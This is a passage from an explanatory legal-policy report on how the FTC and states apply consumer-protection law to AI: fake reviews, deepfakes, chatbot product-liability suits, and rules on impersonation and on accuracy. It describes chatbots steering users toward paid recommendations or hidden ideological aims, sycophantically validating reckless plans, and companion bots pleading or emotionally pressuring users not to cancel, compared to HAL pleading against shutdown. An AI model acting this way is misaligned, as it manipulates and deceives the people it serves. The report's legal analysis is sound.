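Atleson told Near Media in 2026 that he couldn't think of another matter during his time at the FTC that had ended this way. He also said that Rytr had marketed the review feature to businesses, not individuals. The FTC left that point out of its complaint, though it would have strengthened its case. A business has few honest reasons to write customer reviews, so the dissenters' example of a shopper who needs help with a first draft looks less typical.

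One of the podcast's hosts compared the case to the Dutch boy plugging the dam, because anyone can now get reviews in bulk from a general chatbot. His co-host replied that Rytr had made a product out of potential fraud in a way that ChatGPT's maker had not. Both points are fair, and they show the limits of the approach. People who want fake reviews lose little when Rytr drops its feature, because they can use a general chatbot instead, and its supplier is harder to hold liable because the chatbot has so many honest uses.

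Atleson had struggled even more with image generators, which some people use to make child sexual abuse material and intimate pictures of real people without their consent. Some apps are made for that purpose, but many other models are for general use, and people get around whatever guardrails they have. He said he was "mad about it" because companies that released such models openly should have known from the history of deepfakes what would happen. But he found it hard to find a meaningful theory or remedy under the FTC Act.

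Part of the difficulty is that a fake intimate picture harms the person in it even if nobody believes it is real, so the harm doesn't depend on deception. Atleson said the FTC could call the product unfair because it causes more harm than good, which he described as an innovative theory. A means and instrumentalities claim would fit better where people use a generator to impersonate somebody and take money. Even if the FTC won, an order to stop distributing a model would do little about the copies people had already downloaded.

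### Product liability and state lawsuits

Private plaintiffs and states can also use other laws. Atleson counted more than a dozen private lawsuits against AI companies over suicides, mental health crises and violence that allegedly followed conversations with chatbots. Most rely on product liability, which courts long applied mainly to physical goods. The plaintiffs argue that the chatbot's design was defective or that the company failed to warn of its dangers. They can often sue under strict liability, without having to prove that the company was careless or knew what would happen. Because these claims concern the product's design, they also help plaintiffs avoid Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for content their users post.

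State attorneys general have more options than the FTC. Florida's attorney general used product liability in a suit against OpenAI, an approach Atleson called unusual. He explained that Florida's office can bring such common-law claims but the FTC can't. Florida also relied on its consumer protection laws, as did Kentucky when it sued a chatbot company over similar harms. A state doesn't need a theory of supplier liability when it accuses a company of misleading the public about its own chatbot, because the company made the statements itself.

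Product liability wouldn't replace the theory that the FTC tried against Rytr. Product liability law mainly compensates people for personal injury and property damage, so it offers little to someone who hired a bad roofer because of a fake review.

### Supplier liability in the impersonation rule

The FTC also tried to make suppliers liable under a rule, which would have exposed them to civil penalties. In October 2022, it proposed to ban impersonating a government agency or a business and providing the means and instrumentalities to do so. Commenters objected that the clause on suppliers would punish companies that did not know what their customers were doing, and some asked the FTC to require proof of knowledge. The agency dropped the clause from the final rule, which took effect in April 2024.

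The FTC tried again that March in a supplemental proposal, *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024). A supplier would be liable only if it knew or had reason to know that somebody would use its goods or services for impersonation. Ferguson later cited this change as evidence that the FTC itself accepted a knowledge requirement. The proposal would also have banned the impersonation of individuals, which matters for voice cloning. The FTC's *Comment of the Federal Trade Commission* (2024) described scammers who copy a relative's voice to ask for emergency money. A rule limited to government and businesses would not cover a caller who poses as somebody's grandson.

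In December 2024, the FTC gave notice of an informal hearing on the proposal. The proposal would have changed the rule's title, but the agency was still using the old title in September 2026, so it seems never to have adopted the change.

On September 24, 2026, the FTC (2026) asked for comments on whether to update the rule to deal with online platforms whose advertising systems promote impersonation scams. The agency wrote that platforms profit from optimizing ads for third parties "regardless of whether the third parties are legitimate," according to MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026). It alleged that technology companies "internalize the revenue but externalize the risk," as quoted in Law360's *FTC Eyes Tech Cos.' Profits In Fight Against Online Scam Ads*. The request was an advance notice, an early step in making a rule, and comments were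 due by November 30, according to PRIA's *FTC Seeks Comments on Extending Mortgage Ad Info Rules*.

Ferguson's 2024 list of innocent products that people might misuse included "online advertising space." The FTC can distinguish a platform that only sells space from one that also helps find the audience for a scam and earns money from the result. But a platform can be indifferent to whether its advertisers are honest without knowing that a particular one is a fraud. If the agency keeps the knowledge requirement it applied to Rytr, it will need to decide what gives a platform reason to know, such as repeated complaints about the same advertiser. Platforms will probably also invoke Section 230. Atleson said that law was the main reason the FTC's rule on fake reviews put no duties on review platforms, and that a rule with such duties would have been "dead in the water."

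## Chatbots that steer the people who use them

Atleson published "The Luring Test" on May 1, 2023, six weeks after his post on AI fakes. The title is a pun on the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. The post is about steering, which means shaping a chatbot's answers toward a goal that the user did not set and would not expect. A chatbot can steer its users even if it does everything its seller advertised. Atleson applied the existing bans on unfairness and deception to steering and proposed no new legal test.

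### How trust leads to harmful choices

Atleson gave two reasons why people trust chatbots more than they should. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer because machines seem neutral. Someone who would question a salesman's advice about a pension may accept the same advice from a chatbot. The other is humanlike design. When a chatbot calls itself "I" and uses emojis, people can believe that it understands them and is on their side. Chatbots also sound confident even when their answers are made up. Atleson called the result "unearned human trust" and expected companies to take advantage of it.

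Atleson worried most about companies that, "deliberately or not," steer people into harmful decisions about money, health, education, housing or jobs. The FTC had already brought cases over designs that tricked people into accepting financial offers, buying things inside games or giving up on canceling a service. He wrote that manipulation can be unfair or deceptive when it causes people to act against their own goals. The FTC doesn't have to show that the manipulation harmed every customer.

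The FTC would have to prove the usual elements of deception or unfairness, and acting against one's own goals is not an element of either. Suppose a woman asks a budgeting chatbot for the cheapest way to borrow $5,000 for a year. It recommends a loan at 20 percent because the lender pays the chatbot's owner, although she qualifies for one at 10 percent. She pays about $500 more in interest. The owner has deceived her, because she reasonably took the recommendation as an answer to her question and the cost mattered to her choice. The practice is probably unfair too, because she lost money, she couldn't avoid the loss without knowing about the payment, and overcharging her benefits only the lender and the chatbot's owner. If the chatbot had been paid to recommend a dull novel instead, the FTC could still call the hidden payment deceptive, but it would struggle to show the substantial injury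 that unfairness requires.

Atleson's "or not" covers steering that nobody planned. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), a law firm's critique of later FTC policy, describes how models become more likely to tell users what they want to hear, because users prefer validation. Such a chatbot might praise a reckless investment plan even though its maker gains nothing from the investment. The FTC would not have to prove intent, but it would still need to identify something the company did wrong, such as promising impartial advice or ignoring evidence of harm.

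### Paid answers and ethics staff

Atleson expected advertisers to buy places in chatbot answers as they do in search results. He wanted companies to clearly separate paid content from the rest and to tell people when a chatbot is steering them to a website, provider or product because of a commercial relationship. He added that people should know whether they are communicating with a person or a machine.

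Labeling ads is harder in a chatbot's answer than on a page of search results. A search company can mark a single result as an ad, but a chatbot may combine many sources in one paragraph. A general notice that answers "may include sponsored content" wouldn't tell a traveler whether a recommended hotel had paid to be included. To meet Atleson's standard, the company would have to label that recommendation. Putting ads in a separate box makes labeling easier, but it meets the standard only if advertisers don't influence the answer next to it.

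Atleson also advised companies against firing the people who work on AI ethics and responsibility. If the FTC asked a company to show that it had assessed the risks of its chatbot, he wrote, those firings "might not be a good look." Section 5 doesn't require an ethics team, but somebody has to do the work he described, which included training staff and contractors and monitoring what happens after release.

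### Companion and therapy bots

A label gives less protection to someone who already knows a chatbot is a machine but has grown attached to it anyway. Atleson addressed this problem in June 2024 in *Succor Borne Every Minute*, which discusses bots that companies sell as friends, lovers, therapists or simulations of dead relatives. He told the companies not to misrepresent these products, for example by presenting a therapy bot as a licensed psychologist. He described making bots act like humans as a deliberate design choice that inherently risks manipulating people, a risk perhaps greater for children, and he expected companies to reduce that risk before and after release.

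He also told companies not to exploit the attachment to sell people more services or steer them to affiliated businesses. A bot shouldn't plead with a customer who tries to cancel, as the computer HAL 9000 pleads not to be turned off in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Because people tell these bots intimate things, he warned companies against using those disclosures to target unlabeled ads or quietly changing their privacy terms.

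If a bot tells a lonely subscriber who tries to cancel that it will suffer without him, the FTC can call that a false claim about the product. But if the bot only reminds him of their happiest conversations, it may say nothing false. The FTC would then have to argue that the company unfairly kept him paying, and the company would reply that he could have avoided the loss by pressing "cancel." A court would have to decide whether he could reasonably have been expected to cancel under that emotional pressure.

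### The 2025 inquiry into companion chatbots

In June 2025, consumer, labor and privacy organizations asked the FTC and state attorneys general to investigate therapy bots (Marx, 2025, *Groups urge FTC, state AGs to investigate AI therapy bots*). On September 11, the FTC ordered seven operators of companion chatbots to provide information about their advertising and safety practices. Commissioner Holyoak had called for a study of how such bots affect children's mental health, according to DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025). Commissioner Mark Meador began his statement on the inquiry with the suicide of a 16-year-old who had talked with ChatGPT at length. That suicide is among the deaths that have led to lawsuits.

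The FTC used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a broad study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Launches Inquiry Into AI Chatbots Acting as Companions* lists questions about how the companies enforce age restrictions and whether they use or share personal information from conversations. These questions match Atleson's concerns about children and privacy.

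The Washington Times (2025) reported the companies' responses. A Character.AI spokesperson pointed to disclaimers in every chat that its characters aren't real people and that users should treat what the characters say as fiction. The disclaimers address Atleson's demand that people know when they are talking to a machine, but not his concern about attachment. Meta declined to comment on the inquiry, but had pledged the month before to stop its chatbots from discussing self-harm and suicide with teenagers.

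The inquiry has produced little public information. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), published ten months later, describes only the original orders and reports no findings. California moved faster. The law firm Davis+Gilbert reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law in October 2025 requiring companion platforms to tell minors that they are talking to AI and to remind them every three hours. People can sue companies that violate it.

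### The proposed policy statement of July 2026

The FTC returned to the subject of steering on July 1, 2026, this time over ideology. President Trump's Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, had given the agency 90 days to explain when Section 5 overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. Nearly four months after that deadline, the commissioners voted 2-0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement about what they called the suppression of accuracy. Comments closed on July 31. The statement was still a proposal on August 31, according to the Federal Register's record.

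The commissioners argued that AI companies have told consumers, explicitly and implicitly, that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow. They cited xAI's description of its chatbot Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion" and Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure." In their view, consumers therefore reasonably expect accuracy unless told otherwise. A company that secretly designs its system to serve another objective at the expense of accuracy is likely to deceive them. The commissioners' example was a developer that secretly trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions in order to correct "historical injustices."

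According to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, the commissioners also cited research that consumers accept AI outputs without further fact-checking more than 90 percent of the time. PPC Land instead reports that more than 90 percent of users do this. The two measures differ because a user who checks one answer in twenty still accepts 95 percent of them unchecked. Either figure shows that hidden steering could mislead many people, but neither measures what people believe about a developer's aims.

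The commissioners excluded ordinary hallucinations, the false answers that models produce because of technological limits. A developer isn't liable just because its chatbot invents a court case by mistake. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that a company could still be liable for misrepresenting how often hallucinations occur. According to ZwillGen, the commissioners also exempted cybersecurity measures and limits on speech that the First Amendment doesn't protect.

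A company can avoid liability by disclosing its other objectives. A sentence in the terms of service is not enough, nor is a single notice that later marketing obscures. The further the system departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure must be. In principle, a company can still build a chatbot with any political outlook, as long as users know about it.

### The claim about Colorado

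The commissioners' main example of a state law that could cause hidden steering was Colorado's AI act. In May 2026, weeks before the original act was due to take effect, Colorado's legislature had replaced it with a narrower law that starts on January 1, 2027. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) says the new version uses existing civil rights laws to judge whether AI systems discriminate in housing, jobs, lending and other important decisions. The commissioners said the new law still "poses many of the same concerns." A developer might be liable for discrimination resulting from a customer's use of its product, so it might distort accurate outputs to protect itself. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) says such steering may be deceptive even if the company is trying to comply with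 state law.

A federal law can override a state law by implication if nobody can obey both, or if the state law obstructs the federal law's purpose. The FTC would have trouble showing that complying with both is impossible, because it accepts disclosure as a remedy, so a developer could adjust its model for Colorado and tell its customers it had done so. Arnold & Porter suggests that the FTC might instead argue that Colorado's law obstructs the federal law's purpose by pushing developers into changes that are difficult to disclose fully.

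Moriarty, who advised Lina Khan when she chaired the FTC, finds the commissioners' argument half-hearted. They wrote only that state law is preempted "to the extent it conflicts" with a federal scheme. Ferguson had called obstruction "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general. Courts decide whether federal law overrides a state's.

### How the statement compares with "The Luring Test"

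Atleson and the commissioners both objected to companies secretly replacing a user's goal with another. They differed on whose goal replaced the user's and on what the FTC would have to prove.

| | "The Luring Test" (2023) | Proposed statement (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interest the steering serves | Mainly the company's or a paying advertiser's | The developer's ideology, or a state's policy |
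| Harm required | Substantial injury for unfairness; a misleading and material point for deception | A misleading and material point |
| Legal test | Unfairness or deception | Deception |
| Role of intent | Covers steering "deliberately or not" | Covers intentional design choices |
| What the company should do | Label paid content and avoid exploiting trust | Disclose the other objective prominently and persistently |

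The commissioners relied on deception alone, so they didn't have to show that a slanted answer injures anyone. Moriarty thinks Ferguson doubts claims of injury that nobody can measure. But they must then treat general marketing as an implied promise that a chatbot has no hidden ideology. Moriarty compares this with the FTC's International Harvester case, in which staff argued that selling a product implies that it is reasonably safe. The commissioners of the time refused to call a pure omission deceptive, because that theory would have had almost no limits, and relied on unfairness instead.

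The theory also covers much more than ideology. Moriarty points out that users might reasonably expect product recommendations to serve them and not advertisers. Atleson's demand about paid answers reflects the same expectation, and it fits the commissioners' reasoning better than their own example does. If a hotel pays for a recommendation, the FTC can use the contract to prove the payment, and few travelers would expect that payment to influence the answer. It would be much harder to prove that a developer slanted a historical answer for ideological reasons.

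Ferguson had earlier been more cautious about applying Section 5 to chatbots. When the FTC referred a complaint against Snap, the company behind Snapchat, to the Justice Department, he dissented, saying the complaint misread the FTC Act and conflicted with the First Amendment. Around the same time, three states accused Snap of falsely claiming that its My AI chatbot was safe for children. Moriarty finds the dissent hard to reconcile with Ferguson's later position, though the federal complaint isn't public and Ferguson may have had reasons outsiders can't assess.

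### The dispute over accuracy, speech and discrimination

In support of the statement, the FTC argues that users can't protect themselves from a hidden objective because they can't see how a company trained a model or what instructions it added later. Disclosure, it says, would let them protect themselves without banning any model. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from a Washington policy institute, makes a similar point about people who use AI for financial, legal and medical help. Sayyed's comment (2026) offers more limited support, endorsing the principle that AI products are not exempt from Section 5, which the FTC had already applied to DoNotPay, Evolv and Workado.

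Critics reply that a model has no accurate default for a company to steer it away from. ZwillGen explains that training, instructions and controls make a model reliable in the first place. Even to reduce hallucinations, a developer must decide when the model should guess and when it should express uncertainty. The firm asked three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the 20th century and got two different lists, neither of them wrong. All three chatbots listed Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King Jr., but ChatGPT added Einstein, while Claude and Gemini added Henry Ford.

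This is a serious problem for questions of judgment, but less so for factual questions like the commissioners' example. If a company's own documents showed that it had trained a model to give a date it knew to be false, the FTC wouldn't need a general theory of accuracy. Most disputes would be less clear, and the proposal does little to help companies tell ordinary safety training from prohibited steering.

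Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three groups that campaign on digital rights, object on free speech grounds. The Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that social media platforms make protected editorial choices, and the groups argue that developers do too. They ask readers to imagine the FTC ordering a newspaper to change its editorial practices or carry a disclaimer about its ideology. They also object that the commissioners' examples, which included "so-called 'equity'", single out one side of a political debate.

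Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to argue that the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial statements. That argument would work against a company that advertised a chatbot as politically neutral while secretly instructing it to favor a party, but it is weaker if the company promised only accuracy. ICLE, a law and economics research center, examined the major providers' claims and concluded that the FTC may lack a viable basis for enforcement.

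The three digital rights groups suggest requiring companies to publish their system prompts, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a user types anything. The prompts already exist, so a company wouldn't have to describe its own values as a departure from accuracy. Users could then see an instruction to favor an advertiser or a political view, but not a preference the company built in during training.

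Civil rights groups and state officials object to treating anti-discrimination work as possible deception. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026), joined by eight other organizations, asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. The State Attorneys General (2026) called efforts to remove unlawful bias "a Feature, not a Bug." ZwillGen gives the example of facial recognition. Early systems trained mostly on white men's faces worked poorly for women and people with darker skin, and correcting that bias made them more accurate. The FTC's case against Rite Aid concerned the same kind of failure.

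Reducing bias doesn't always improve accuracy. If a developer adjusts a hiring program to recommend men and women at equal rates, the program may become worse at predicting which applicants managers will rate highly. But the adjustment deceives the employer only if it serves an objective the employer wouldn't expect. An employer that must obey discrimination law has good reason to expect and want a program that helps it comply.
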